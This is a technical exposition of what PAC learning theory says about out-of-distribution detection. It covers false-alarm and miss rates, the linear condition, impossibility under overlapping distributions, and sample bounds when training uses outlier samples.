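# Learning to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data from Outlier Samples: What PAC Theory Says Is Possible

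## The detection problem and what it means to learn it

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether an input comes from the same source as a machine-learning system's training data. A classifier trained on photographs of ten kinds of object has no correct answer for a photograph of a house number, but it will still output one of its ten classes, often with high confidence. A detector flags such inputs so that a person or a more cautious procedure can handle them. Anomaly detection and novelty detection are closely related tasks.

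The training data represent a distribution $P_{\text{in}}$, and draws from it are in-distribution (ID) data. At test time, the learner may also see outliers, which are draws from some other distribution $P_{\text{out}}$. In the standard setting, the learner has samples only from $P_{\text{in}}$. One remedy is to collect some outliers and train on them too, but whether that brings a guarantee depends on how the collected outliers relate to the ones that appear later.

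### A detector and its two kinds of error

One of the simplest detectors reuses the classifier. For each input $x$, a classifier with $k$ classes outputs softmax probabilities $f_1(x), \dots, f_k(x)$, which are non-negative and sum to one. Hendrycks and Gimpel showed in 2017 that the largest of these probabilities tends to be lower on anomalous inputs than on ID inputs. The detector flags $x$ whenever $\max_c f_c(x)$ falls below a threshold.

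Suppose the threshold is 0.6 and the classes include trucks and dogs but not house numbers or wolves. A clear picture of a truck gets probability 0.97 for "truck" and passes. A house number's highest probability is 0.41, for "truck", so the detector flags it. The detector also flags a blurred truck at 0.55, which is a false alarm. A wolf that the network labels "dog" with probability 0.93 passes, which is a miss.

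Any detector, however complicated inside, is a function $h$ that returns 1 for "ID" and 0 for "outlier". Its false-alarm rate is the probability of flagging an ID input, and its miss rate is the probability of accepting an outlier:

$$\text{FA}(h) = P_{\text{in}}(h(x) = 0), \qquad \text{Miss}(h) = P_{\text{out}}(h(x) = 1).$$

To combine the two into one number, one needs to know how common outliers are. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, model the stream of test inputs as a mixture

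$$P_\alpha = (1-\alpha)P_{\text{in}} + \alpha P_{\text{out}},$$

where $\alpha$ is the outlier share. Each test input carries a hidden label $y$, 1 for ID and 0 for outlier, and the detector pays the 0-1 loss $\mathbf{1}\{h(x) \neq y\}$. (The printed definition has an equals sign there, evidently a slip.) The expected loss is the risk:

$$R^\alpha(h) = (1-\alpha)\,\text{FA}(h) + \alpha\,\text{Miss}(h).$$

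Of 10,000 test inputs with $\alpha = 0.1$, 9,000 are ID and 1,000 are outliers. A detector with a 5% false-alarm rate and a 20% miss rate raises 450 false alarms and misses 200 outliers, so its risk is 650/10,000, or 6.5%. The table compares this detector with two others that apply a stricter and a looser threshold to the same invented score.

| Threshold | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Risk at α = 0.1 | Risk at α = 0.5 |
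|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags little | 1% | 40% | 4.9% | 20.5% |
| Middle | 5% | 20% | 6.5% | 12.5% |
| Flags much | 15% | 5% | 14.0% | 10.0% |

The best threshold changes with $\alpha$. When outliers are very rare, the risk can even be lower without a detector. At $\alpha = 0.01$, accepting everything has a risk of 1%, which is lower than any row of the table would give at that $\alpha$.

The Neyman–Pearson criterion, which comes from the theory of statistical tests, avoids the dependence on $\alpha$. It sets a ceiling $c$ on the false-alarm rate and selects the detector with the lowest miss rate under that ceiling. With $c = 5\%$, the middle threshold is the best choice at every outlier share. If both distributions have known densities $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$, then by the Neyman–Pearson lemma the optimal detector flags inputs where the ratio $p_{\text{out}}(x)/p_{\text{in}}(x)$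 exceeds a cutoff, chosen so that the false-alarm rate equals $c$ (ties at the cutoff may need a coin flip). A learner has only samples, so it can at best meet the ceiling and the optimal miss rate approximately.

Experimenters often swap the roles, fixing the miss rate at 5% and reporting the false-alarm rate, known as FPR95. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) reports an FPR95 of 34.9% for the maximum-softmax detector on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, averaged over several sets of test outliers. The tests contain one outlier for every five ID inputs, so $\alpha = 1/6$ and the risk at that threshold is about 30%. Accepting every input would have a lower risk, under 17%. The detector still ranks inputs usefully, but a user who needs to catch nearly all outliers must accept more false alarms, and the risk counts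 each false alarm as heavily as a miss.

### PAC learning

Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning is the standard mathematical account of when a finite sample is enough to learn from. In ordinary classification, the learner sees both labels. An unknown distribution $D$ generates inputs with labels 0 or 1, and the learner receives $m$ independent labeled examples. It uses them to choose a rule $h$ from a hypothesis class $H$, a set of candidate rules fixed before any data arrive. For the softmax detector, $H$ could be the set of all thresholds on the score.

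The guarantee has two tolerances. The accuracy $\varepsilon$ is how far the chosen rule may fall short of the best one in the class. The failure probability $\delta$ is there because any sample can be unrepresentative by bad luck, as when a fair coin lands heads ten times running. A class $H$ is PAC learnable if some learner and some function $m(\varepsilon, \delta)$ exist such that, for every distribution $D$, a sample of at least $m(\varepsilon,\delta)$ examples gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

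$$R(h) \le \inf_{h' \in H} R(h') + \varepsilon.$$

The gap $R(h) - \inf_{h' \in H} R(h')$ is the excess risk. In the realizable case, some rule in $H$ makes no error, so the infimum is zero and the learner has to get its risk below $\varepsilon$. In the agnostic case, there may be no such rule, and the learner only has to come close to the lowest risk achievable in $H$. If every rule in $H$ has high risk, the learner's risk can therefore be large even when its excess risk is small.

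The usual learner is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which chooses a rule in $H$ with the fewest errors on the sample. A poor rule may look good on that sample by chance. For a finite class in the realizable case, a short calculation bounds the probability that this happens.

Call a rule bad if its risk exceeds $\varepsilon$. A particular bad rule labels one random example correctly with probability below $1-\varepsilon$, and since the examples are independent, it labels all $m$ correctly with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m \le e^{-\varepsilon m}$. There are at most $|H|$ bad rules, so the probability that any of them gets through the whole sample without an error is at most $|H|e^{-\varepsilon m}$. ERM always returns a rule with no errors on the sample, because a perfect rule is in the class, and so it can return a bad rule only if a bad rule has got through. Setting $|H|e^{-\varepsilon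 m} \le \delta$ and solving for $m$ gives

$$m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{|H|}{\delta}.$$

With 1,000 candidate rules, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.01$, 231 examples suffice. With a million rules, 369 suffice, because this number grows with the logarithm of the number of rules.

The agnostic case needs more examples because the learner has to estimate every rule's error rate to within $\varepsilon/2$. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average strays from its mean, gives a sufficient sample size of $\frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2|H|}{\delta}$. For the same 1,000 rules and the same tolerances, that is 9,765 examples. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) gives the standard textbook treatment.

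Most classes of interest are infinite, and for them the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension replaces $\ln|H|$. It is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Rules on the real line that flag everything above a threshold have VC dimension 1, because they can give a single point either label but can't flag the lower of two points while accepting the higher. Rules that accept an interval and flag everything else have VC dimension 2. They can label two points in all four ways, but with three points they can't accept the outer two and flag the middle one. In ordinary binary classification, a class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, a result known as the fundamental theorem of statistical learning.

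### Learning a detector from ID samples alone

Detection differs from this account because the risk involves both $P_{\text{in}}$ and $P_{\text{out}}$, but the sample comes from $P_{\text{in}}$ only. This is roughly like removing every example labeled "outlier" from the training set but keeping them all in the test set. ERM alone is useless on such a sample because the rule "accept everything" makes no training error.

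The learner's knowledge of outliers has to come from assumptions. A domain is a pair $(P_{\text{in}}, P_{\text{out}})$, and a domain space $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of domains for which one learner has to work. The learner knows $\mathcal{D}$ but not which of its domains it faces. For example, $\mathcal{D}$ might contain every pair whose supports (the regions that carry the probability) lie at least some fixed distance apart. PAC theory for classification needs no such restriction, since its guarantee covers every distribution. For detection, choosing $\mathcal{D}$ is most of the problem because no finite training procedure can guarantee catching all outliers if they are unrestricted, according to the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025).

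Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, took up the PAC learnability of detection as an open problem. The definition that follows is the one Garov and Chaudhuri use. Detection is uniformly learnable for $\mathcal{D}$ in $H$ if there is a learner and a function $N(\varepsilon,\delta)$ such that, for every domain in $\mathcal{D}$, the learner draws at most $N(\varepsilon,\delta)$ ID samples and outputs a detector $h \in H$ that satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

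$$R^\alpha(h) \le \inf_{h' \in H} R^\alpha(h') + \varepsilon.$$

"Uniformly" means that $N$ may depend on the tolerances but not on the domain. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), the journal version of the earlier work, instead requires the expected excess risk after $n$ samples to stay below some $\varepsilon_n$ that shrinks to zero and is the same for every domain. For a bounded loss, the two requirements are equivalent. By Markov's inequality, the excess risk reaches $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $\varepsilon_n/\varepsilon$, which is at most $\delta$ once $\varepsilon_n \le \varepsilon\delta$. If $\varepsilon_n$ were $1/\sqrt{n}$, then $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.1$ would require 40,000 samples. Conversely, for the 0-1 loss, a guarantee with tolerances $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ keeps the expected excess risk below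 $\varepsilon + \delta$.

Non-uniform learnability drops the requirement of a common sample size, so the number of ID samples the learner draws may depend on the domain. The learner must still stop with probability one, and its output must satisfy the same inequality with probability at least $1-\delta$.

A toy case shows the difference. Suppose ID inputs fall with equal probability on $k$ integers, outliers fall on other integers, and the learner doesn't know $k$. A detector that accepts exactly the integers it has seen never accepts an outlier, and its expected false-alarm rate after $n$ draws is $(1-1/k)^n$. After 50 draws, this rate is 0.5% when $k = 10$ but 95% when $k = 1{,}000$, so no $n$ chosen in advance works for every $k$. The learner can instead keep drawing until a long run of fresh samples contains no new integer. Lengthening the run at each attempt can keep the total chance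 of stopping too early below $\delta$, and the learner still eventually stops for every $k$.

The weaker notion still provides a guarantee, since the learner determines when it has seen enough data. But the number of samples it needs can't be set in advance, so a fixed dataset may be too small.

The two groups also treat the outlier share $\alpha$ differently. Garov and Chaudhuri let the learner know $\alpha$, while Fang and colleagues concentrate on domain spaces where $\alpha$ can take any value and the learner has no information about it. (Fang and colleagues also ask the system to sort ID inputs into their classes, but with a single ID class their problem is the one described here.) The difference in what the learner knows doesn't matter in the realizable case, because a learner that knows $\alpha$ can aim for a risk of $\varepsilon \cdot \min\{\alpha, 1-\alpha\}$. For $\alpha = 0.1$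 and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the target is 0.005. Meeting the target forces both the false-alarm rate and the miss rate below $\varepsilon$, which keeps the risk below $\varepsilon$ at every outlier share. The two settings are not equivalent in the agnostic case. This is plainest when ID data and outliers overlap, because the best detector then depends on $\alpha$, which the learner in Fang and colleagues' setting doesn't know.

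### Adding outlier samples

Practitioners have long included outliers in the training set. Hendrycks and colleagues (2019) named the practice outlier exposure. They continued training a trained classifier with the usual classification loss on ID data plus a penalty that pushes the softmax probabilities toward uniform on auxiliary outliers. They drew these outliers from large public collections, using 80 Million Tiny Images (scraped from the web) for small photographs, ImageNet-22K for larger ones, and Wikipedia sentences for text. To keep the auxiliary and test outliers disjoint, they removed images that also appeared in the CIFAR datasets or in the smaller ImageNet-1K. Outlier exposure lowered the FPR95 from 34.9% to 9.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 66.3% to 14.0% on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. It also enabled a house-number classifier exposed to natural photographs to detect emojis.

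These collections stand in for the outliers a detector will meet in use. *AP-OOD* (2026), which uses the web-text corpus C4 in this role, notes that training outliers that fully represent those met in use are hard to find. Some collections are poor substitutes. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) found random natural images not very informative on MVTec-AD, a dataset of manufacturing defects, where the anomalies are subtle. Rules on whether auxiliary and test outliers may overlap also vary. *Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes the usual formulation as allowing some overlap, but forbids it in its own benchmark by taking the two sets from different groups of datasets. In a benchmark, this choice affects how fair the scoring is, but a theoretical guarantee depends almost entirely on how the two sets of outliers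 are related.

Neither line of theory covers this situation. Fang and colleagues call access to outliers in training a strong assumption that may not hold in the real world, and Garov and Chaudhuri consider only learners with no information about the outliers. Their theorems, positive and negative, assume the learner trains only on ID samples, so their impossibility results don't by themselves rule out success with auxiliary data.

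The definitions extend easily to a learner that receives $n$ samples $x_1, \dots, x_n$ from $P_{\text{in}}$ and $m$ samples $z_1, \dots, z_m$ from an auxiliary distribution $P_{\text{aux}}$, with each sample labeled by its source. The learner outputs a detector whose excess risk on the test mixture of $P_{\text{in}}$ and $P_{\text{out}}$ should be at most $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over both samples. Learnability is uniform if one pair of sample sizes, depending only on $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, works for every permitted combination of the three distributions. The assumptions must link $P_{\text{aux}}$ to $P_{\text{out}}$, because otherwise the auxiliary sample could be irrelevant.

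When $\alpha$ is known, ERM has a direct counterpart, which minimizes

$$\hat{R}(h) = (1-\alpha)\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\{h(x_i)=0\} \;+\; \alpha\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\{h(z_j)=1\}.$$

The weights account for the outlier share, so $m$ and $n$ need not match the proportion of outliers to ID inputs at test time. For example, a learner can train on a million auxiliary outliers even if only one test input in a hundred is an outlier. For a Neyman–Pearson guarantee, the learner would instead minimize the auxiliary miss rate among detectors whose false-alarm rate on the $x_i$ stays under the ceiling, and $\alpha$ would drop out. In both versions, the ID sample estimates the test-time false-alarm rate, but the auxiliary sample estimates the miss rate on $P_{\text{aux}}$, which may differ from the miss rate on $P_{\text{out}}$. If $P_{\text{aux}} = P_{\text{out}}$, this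 is ordinary binary classification with a sample from each class, and the usual theory applies.

Outside that case, what a learner can achieve depends on which kind of information it has:

- With ID samples only, everything it knows about outliers comes from the choice of domain space.
- It may have samples from every outlier distribution that can occur, if there are finitely many.
- It may have samples from some outlier distributions and meet others at test time.
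- It may know a background distribution, such as the uniform distribution on a box, and use draws from it in place of real outliers.
- It may have a small set of known anomalies and add artificial ones from such a background.
- It may have an unlabeled mixture next to its ID samples, in which an often unknown fraction $\pi$, the contamination, consists of outliers.

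## Outliers that overlap the in-distribution data

Suppose ID inputs fall uniformly on the interval from 0 to 1, and outliers fall uniformly on the interval from 0.8 to 1.8. An input at 0.3 must be ID and an input at 1.4 must be an outlier, but an input at 0.9 could be either. Both densities equal 1 there, so even someone who knew the two distributions exactly couldn't tell where it came from. The distributions overlap, meaning that both put density on a common set of positive measure. (It isn't enough for the supports to touch. If the outliers fell between 1 and 2, the supports would share the point 1, but a detector that accepts everything below 1 would have zero risk.)

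A sensible detector accepts everything below 0.8 and flags everything above 1. The interval between 0.8 and 1 contains 20% of the ID inputs and 20% of the outliers. Accepting inputs in this interval gives a miss rate of 20% and no false alarms, while flagging them gives a false alarm rate of 20% and no misses.

| Outlier share α | Risk if it accepts the overlap | Risk if it flags the overlap | Risk if it flips a fair coin there | Lowest possible risk |
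|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 2% | 18% | 10% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 18% | 2% | 10% | 2% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% | 10% | 0% |

The lowest risk is $0.2\min\{\alpha, 1-\alpha\}$. A learner that knows $\alpha$ can achieve it by accepting the overlap when $\alpha$ is below one half and flagging it otherwise. A learner that doesn't know $\alpha$ has to treat the overlap the same way for every value of $\alpha$.

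### The linear condition

Fang and colleagues express this conflict as a condition on the domain space and the hypothesis class $H$, which they call the linear condition. For every domain in the space and every $\alpha$ in $[0,1)$, it requires

$$\inf_{h \in H} R^\alpha(h) = (1-\alpha)\inf_{h \in H}\text{FA}(h) + \alpha\inf_{h \in H}\text{Miss}(h).$$

On the right-hand side, one detector can minimize the false-alarm rate and a different one can minimize the miss rate, so the right-hand side can never exceed the left-hand side. The two sides are equal exactly when, for any tolerance, some single detector in $H$ comes within that tolerance of the lowest false-alarm rate and the lowest miss rate at once. In the interval example, accepting everything gives no false alarms and flagging everything gives no misses, so the right-hand side is zero, while the left-hand side is 10% at $\alpha = 0.5$.

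The condition is necessary because a learner with no information about $\alpha$ outputs the same detector for every $\alpha$. Its risk averaged over training samples, $(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}[\text{FA}] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}[\text{Miss}]$, is therefore linear in $\alpha$. The lowest achievable risk is the lower envelope of such lines, one for each detector in $H$, and it may bend. If detection is learnable, the learner's line gets arbitrarily close to the envelope at every $\alpha$ as the sample grows, so the envelope must be straight too. It runs from the lowest false-alarm rate at $\alpha = 0$ to the lowest miss rate at $\alpha = 1$, and the straight line between those two values is the right-hand side of the condition.

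In their conference paper, Fang and colleagues plotted the lowest risk alongside the risk of a detector based on an energy score, the logarithm of the summed exponentials of a network's outputs. They trained the detector on 15,000, 20,000 and 25,000 samples. Its risk plots were straight lines, so they couldn't match the lowest risk when the distributions overlapped, because that plot was bent. The lowest risk was a straight line when there was no overlap.

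The argument still holds if the learner also receives outlier samples, provided that they were collected separately. A thousand images from an outlier collection show what outliers look like, but the collector chose how many to include, so their number can't be used to estimate the share of outliers in use. By contrast, the fraction of outliers in a correctly labeled random sample from the test stream would estimate $\alpha$.

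For a domain space that contains a single pair $(P_{\text{in}}, P_{\text{out}})$ with every possible $\alpha$, Fang and colleagues show that the linear condition is also sufficient. The learner in their proof ignores its data. For each sample size $n$, it outputs a detector chosen in advance whose false-alarm rate and miss rate are each within $2/n$ of the lowest possible. The proof of sufficiency therefore shows almost nothing about learning from data. The necessity of the condition is a strong result, because if the condition fails, even a learner that knows both distributions perfectly fails.

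### How overlap rules out learning

Overlap breaks the linear condition whenever $H$ can bring the false-alarm rate to zero with one detector and the miss rate to zero with another. To prove it, let $f_{\text{in}}$ and $f_{\text{out}}$ be the two densities with respect to a common measure $\mu$, and let $A_k$ be the set of inputs where both are at least $1/k$. These sets grow to fill the whole overlap as $k$ increases, so one of them must have positive measure. At each point of that $A_k$, a detector either flags, which adds at least $(1-\alpha)/k$ to the integral that gives its risk, or accepts, which adds at least $\alpha/k$. Every detector therefore satisfies

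$$R^\alpha(h) \ge \frac{\min\{\alpha, 1-\alpha\}}{k}\,\mu(A_k) > 0 \qquad (0 < \alpha < 1),$$

while the right-hand side of the linear condition is zero. In the interval example, $k = 1$ and $\mu(A_1) = 0.2$, and the bound is exact.

The impossibility theorem for the space of all domains follows quickly from the linear condition and covers every hypothesis class with at least two different detectors. At some point $a$, one of these detectors accepts and the other flags. The space of all domains includes a pair $P_{\text{in}}$ and $P_{\text{out}}$ that both put all their mass on $a$. On this pair, one detector has no false alarms and the other has no misses, but the distributions overlap completely, so the linear condition fails.

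This pair also shows how large the excess risk can be. Let $p$ be the probability that the learner's output flags $a$, taken over its random sample and any coin flips it uses. Its expected risk is $(1-\alpha)p + \alpha(1-p)$, and the lowest possible risk is $\min\{\alpha, 1-\alpha\}$. The excess risk is close to $p$ when $\alpha$ is close to 0, and close to $1-p$ when $\alpha$ is close to 1. Since $p$ and $1-p$ can't both be below one half, the worst excess risk over $\alpha$ is at least 1/2. Outlier samples don't help, because every one of them is $a$ and the learner is only missing information about $\alpha$.

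A similar calculation shows how much excess risk can result from not knowing $\alpha$ in any domain, as long as $H$ contains the detector that accepts everything and the one that flags everything. As a function of $\alpha$, the excess risk of a fixed detector $h$ is a straight line minus a concave curve, so it is largest at one end of the range of $\alpha$. It equals the false-alarm rate at one end and the miss rate at the other, so the worst excess risk is the larger of $\text{FA}(h)$ and $\text{Miss}(h)$.

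The two distributions share a probability mass of $\omega = \int \min\{f_{\text{in}}, f_{\text{out}}\}\,d\mu$. Any detector's two error rates add up to at least $\omega$, so the larger one is at least $\omega/2$. The detector that flags points where $f_{\text{out}}$ exceeds $f_{\text{in}}$ has error rates that add up to exactly $\omega$, so its worst excess risk is at most $\omega$. In the point-mass example, $\omega$ is 1, and in the interval example it is 0.2. If $\omega$ were 0.001, a learner that knew both distributions could keep its excess risk to at most 0.1 percentage points at every $\alpha$. Detection would still count as unlearnable, because the definition requires the excess risk to shrink to zero.

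### Neural networks and several ID classes

A larger or better-designed network doesn't avoid the problem. Fang and colleagues consider fully connected ReLU networks and detectors that threshold a softmax or energy score computed from such a network. They prove that with a single ID class, one overlapping domain in the space is enough to make detection unlearnable for these detectors if $\alpha$ can take any value. These hypothesis classes can produce constant outputs, so they include a detector that accepts everything and one that flags everything, and the overlap argument applies.

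Detection with several ID classes is less clear. The system must then also sort ID inputs into their classes. If those classes overlap one another, even the best system makes mistakes on ID data, so the lowest ID risk is no longer zero and the proof no longer applies. Fang and colleagues conjecture that detection is then learnable in some special cases despite the overlap with outliers. In the conference paper, they go further and suggest multi-class detection wherever overlap is unavoidable.

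Whether the linear condition holds can depend on the loss. Suppose every ID input is the same ambiguous picture, labeled "cat" half the time and "dog" half the time, and every outlier is that picture too. Under the 0-1 loss, guessing a class on ID data has an expected loss of 1/2 and flagging has a loss of 1, so the best choice on ID data conflicts with the best choice on outliers. If the loss for a false alarm is only 0.3, flagging is the best choice on both, and the linear condition holds. This example only weakly supports the general advice, because the extra class removes the conflict here only because the system should flag the ambiguous picture anyway.

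It's also hard to know how often real tasks involve overlap. Fang and colleagues say only that it may occur in some near-OOD detection tasks, in which outliers resemble ID data in content or style, and they leave the theory of near-OOD detection as an open question. An example of near-OOD detection is training a detector on CIFAR-10 and testing it on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 other classes. Two kinds of picture can look much alike without overlapping if they differ in some detail that a good detector could use.

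### Not knowing which outlier will appear

Detection can fail even when the learner knows $\alpha$. Let $\alpha = 1/2$, let $P_{\text{in}}$ be uniform on two points $a$ and $b$, and suppose the test outliers are either all at $a$ or all at $b$. If they are all at $a$, half of the test inputs are outliers, a quarter are ID inputs at $a$, and a quarter are ID inputs at $b$. The best detector flags $a$ and accepts $b$. It errs only on the ID inputs at $a$, so its risk is 1/4. The case where the outliers are all at $b$ is symmetric.

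A learner that doesn't know which case it faces flags $a$ with some probability $p$ and $b$ with some probability $q$. Its expected risks in the two domains are

$$R_a = \frac{p+q}{4} + \frac{1-p}{2}, \qquad R_b = \frac{p+q}{4} + \frac{1-q}{2}.$$

These add up to 1 for every $p$ and $q$, so one of them is at least 1/2. Every learner therefore has an excess risk of at least 1/4 in one of the two domains. Training samples of both outliers don't change this, because they are equally consistent with both domains. They show that $a$ and $b$ are both possible outliers, but not which one will appear in use.

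The area under the ROC curve (AUC) separates this difficulty from the unknown outlier share. AUC evaluates a ranking function $r$, which gives higher values to inputs that look more like ID data, and it needs no threshold. With $x$ drawn from $P_{\text{in}}$ and $x'$ drawn from $P_{\text{out}}$, it is

$$\text{AUC}(r) = P\big(r(x) > r(x')\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}P\big(r(x) = r(x')\big).$$

A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and a random one has an AUC of 1/2. The AUC formula doesn't include $\alpha$, but that alone doesn't establish that the impossibility results disappear.

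They don't, as the domains with outliers at $a$ or at $b$ show. If the outlier is always $a$, the best ranking puts $b$ above $a$. An ID input at $b$ ranks above the outlier and an ID input at $a$ ties with it, so the AUC is $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{4} = \frac{3}{4}$. For any fixed ranking, the average of its AUCs in the two domains is its AUC against an equal mixture of the two outliers. That mixture is $P_{\text{in}}$ itself, and any ranking of a distribution against itself has an AUC of 1/2. The learner's AUC is therefore at most 1/2 in one of the two domains, at least 1/4 below the best AUC.

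Fang and colleagues derive this from a linear condition for AUC, which requires that, for a fixed $P_{\text{in}}$, the best AUC against a mixture of two outlier distributions equals the weighted average of the best AUCs against each. The example violates this condition because the best AUC against the equal mixture is 1/2, while the average is 3/4. So no learner succeeds under AUC in the space of all domains if the class contains two ranking functions that order some pair of points in opposite ways.

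Under risk with $\alpha$ unknown, a single pair $(P_{\text{in}}, P_{\text{out}})$ can be enough to make every learner fail. The impossibility results for AUC need at least two outlier distributions whose best rankings conflict, because a learner that knows the pair can output the best ranking for it. In the general result, each outlier distribution overlaps the ID data in a region where the other has no probability mass. The narrower version for neural networks and score-based detectors assumes discrete distributions, a class that can rank any chosen point below all others, and two domains with the same $P_{\text{in}}$. In each domain, all the outliers sit at a single point of the ID data, and that point differs between the two domains.

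### Training on the outliers that will appear

Samples from the actual test-time $P_{\text{out}}$ solve the problem when the obstacle is not knowing which outlier will appear. In the example with $a$ and $b$, one sample is enough. If the learner knows $\alpha$, the same approach works for every domain, with or without overlap, because the task becomes ordinary binary classification.

Suppose the learner has $n$ samples from $P_{\text{in}}$ and $m$ samples from $P_{\text{out}}$, and chooses the detector $\hat{h}$ in a finite class $H$ with the lowest weighted empirical risk $\hat{R}(h)$, which weights the error rates on the two samples by $1-\alpha$ and $\alpha$. Changing one ID sample moves $\hat{R}(h)$ by at most $(1-\alpha)/n$, and changing one outlier sample moves it by at most $\alpha/m$. Hoeffding's inequality adds up the squares of these amounts over all samples:

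$$P\big(|\hat{R}(h) - R^\alpha(h)| \ge t\big) \le 2e^{-2t^2/V}, \qquad V = \frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{n} + \frac{\alpha^2}{m}.$$

Summing over the class bounds the chance that any estimate is off by $t$ or more. Setting this bound equal to $\delta$ gives $t = \sqrt{V\ln(2|H|/\delta)/2}$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every estimate is within $t$ of the true risk. The chosen detector may then look better than it is by $t$, and the best one may look worse than it is by $t$, so

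$$R^\alpha(\hat{h}) \le \min_{h \in H} R^\alpha(h) + \sqrt{2V\ln\frac{2|H|}{\delta}}.$$

For an infinite class of VC dimension $d$, standard theory gives a bound of the same kind. Up to a constant factor, the excess risk is at most

$$(1-\alpha)\sqrt{\frac{d+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}} + \alpha\sqrt{\frac{d+\ln(1/\delta)}{m}}.$$

A finite VC dimension is therefore enough for learning, as in ordinary classification. Overlap raises the lowest achievable risk, but the learner can still approach that minimum.

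If the two samples match the test proportions, with $n = (1-\alpha)N$ and $m = \alpha N$, then $V = 1/N$ and the bound is the same as for $N$ ordinary labeled examples. This split also needs the fewest samples in total. For 1,000 detectors, $\varepsilon = 0.05$, $\delta = 0.01$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the bound requires 8,789 ID samples and 977 outliers. With only 200 outliers, it requires 15,456 ID samples. With 97 or fewer, no amount of ID data brings the bound down to 0.05.

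When outliers are rare, a low excess risk does not guarantee a low miss rate. At $\alpha = 0.1$, a detector with an excess risk of 0.05 can have a miss rate 50 percentage points above that of the best detector with the same false-alarm rate. Reducing this gap to 5 points requires $\varepsilon = 0.005$ and about a hundred times as many samples.

The learner doesn't need to know $\alpha$ precisely. If it trains with a guess $\alpha'$, the risk of any detector changes by $|\alpha' - \alpha|\cdot|\text{FA}(h) - \text{Miss}(h)|$, which is at most $|\alpha' - \alpha|$. This error can enter twice, once for the chosen detector and once for the best one, so it adds at most $2|\alpha' - \alpha|$ to the excess risk. For example, guessing 0.12 when the true share is 0.10 adds at most 4 percentage points. The guarantee becomes uninformative only when the learner knows almost nothing about $\alpha$.

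### Removing the outlier share from the goal

Under the Neyman–Pearson criterion, which caps the false-alarm rate at $c$, the learner does not need $\alpha$ because each error rate depends on only one of the two distributions. In the interval example with $c = 5\%$, the best detector flags a quarter of the overlap and everything above 1. It misses 15% of outliers whether they are rare or common.

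With $n$ ID samples and $m$ samples from the test-time $P_{\text{out}}$, the learner can pick the detector with the lowest miss rate on its outlier sample, among those whose false-alarm rate on the ID sample is at most $c + s_n$. Here

$$s_n = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(4|H|/\delta)}{2n}},$$

and $s_m$ is the same expression with $m$ in place of $n$. By Hoeffding's inequality, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every false-alarm estimate is within $s_n$ of the truth and every miss estimate is within $s_m$. The best detector under the ceiling then remains among the candidates. The chosen detector has a false-alarm rate of at most $c + 2s_n$ and a miss rate at most $2s_m$ above the best one.

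For 1,000 detectors and $\delta = 0.01$, 10,000 ID samples keep the false-alarm rate within 5.1 percentage points of the ceiling, and 1,000 outliers keep the miss rate within 16.1 percentage points of the optimum. Unlike in the guarantee for mixed risk, the factor $\alpha$ does not shrink the error from having few outliers, so this guarantee usually needs more of them.

A detector can meet this criterion and still be no better than chance. If both distributions put all their probability on the same point $a$, the optimal detector with a false-alarm rate of at most 5% flags $a$ at random 5% of the time, so it misses 95% of outliers. The learner can attain this optimum.

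The criterion also doesn't remove the need to know $P_{\text{out}}$. In the example with ID data on $a$ and $b$, with $c = 1/2$, a learner that knows which point is the outlier can flag that point alone and miss nothing. A learner that doesn't know must keep $p + q \le 1$, so its miss rates $1-p$ and $1-q$ add up to at least 1, and it misses at least half of the outliers in at least one of the two domains.

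### When knowing the outlier share matters

Garov and Chaudhuri remark that knowing $\alpha$ can make detection learnable even for domains with overlapping supports. In the simplest case, the single-point example, a learner that knows $\alpha$ accepts $a$ if $\alpha$ is below one half and flags it otherwise, which gives zero excess risk without any data. But knowing $\alpha$ isn't always enough. In the example with outliers at $a$ or at $b$, $\alpha$ is fixed at 1/2, yet no learner can succeed without samples from the actual test outlier.

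They distinguish three settings: $\alpha$ is fixed and known, fixed but unknown, or free to take any value. In the realizable case they prove that a domain space learnable in one of these settings is learnable in all of them, because a low enough target for the risk keeps both error rates below $\varepsilon$. (The printed proof divides $\varepsilon$ by $\min\{\alpha, 1-\alpha\}$ where it should multiply.)

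Outside the realizable case, Garov and Chaudhuri consider detection with a completely unknown $\alpha$ practically impossible without unrealistic assumptions. That is right if the excess risk has to vanish, though the loss may be tolerable when the shared mass is small. They also suggest changing the goal, since the label of an input in the overlap is random even for someone who knows the domain exactly. The detector would accept inputs with a probability that depends on $\alpha$, so that the accepted inputs are distributed much like ID data, rather than predict the label. Another option would be to let the detector abstain on ambiguous inputs.

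When the in-distribution and outlier distributions overlap, no hypothesis class makes the problem realizable, because every detector has a risk of at least $\int \min\{(1-\alpha)f_{\text{in}}, \alpha f_{\text{out}}\}\,d\mu$, which is positive. Knowing $\alpha$ can therefore matter only when the distributions overlap or the class is too small to separate them. If the supports are disjoint and the class is rich enough, any remaining difficulty comes from not knowing where the outliers are.

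## Samples from every outlier distribution in a finite family

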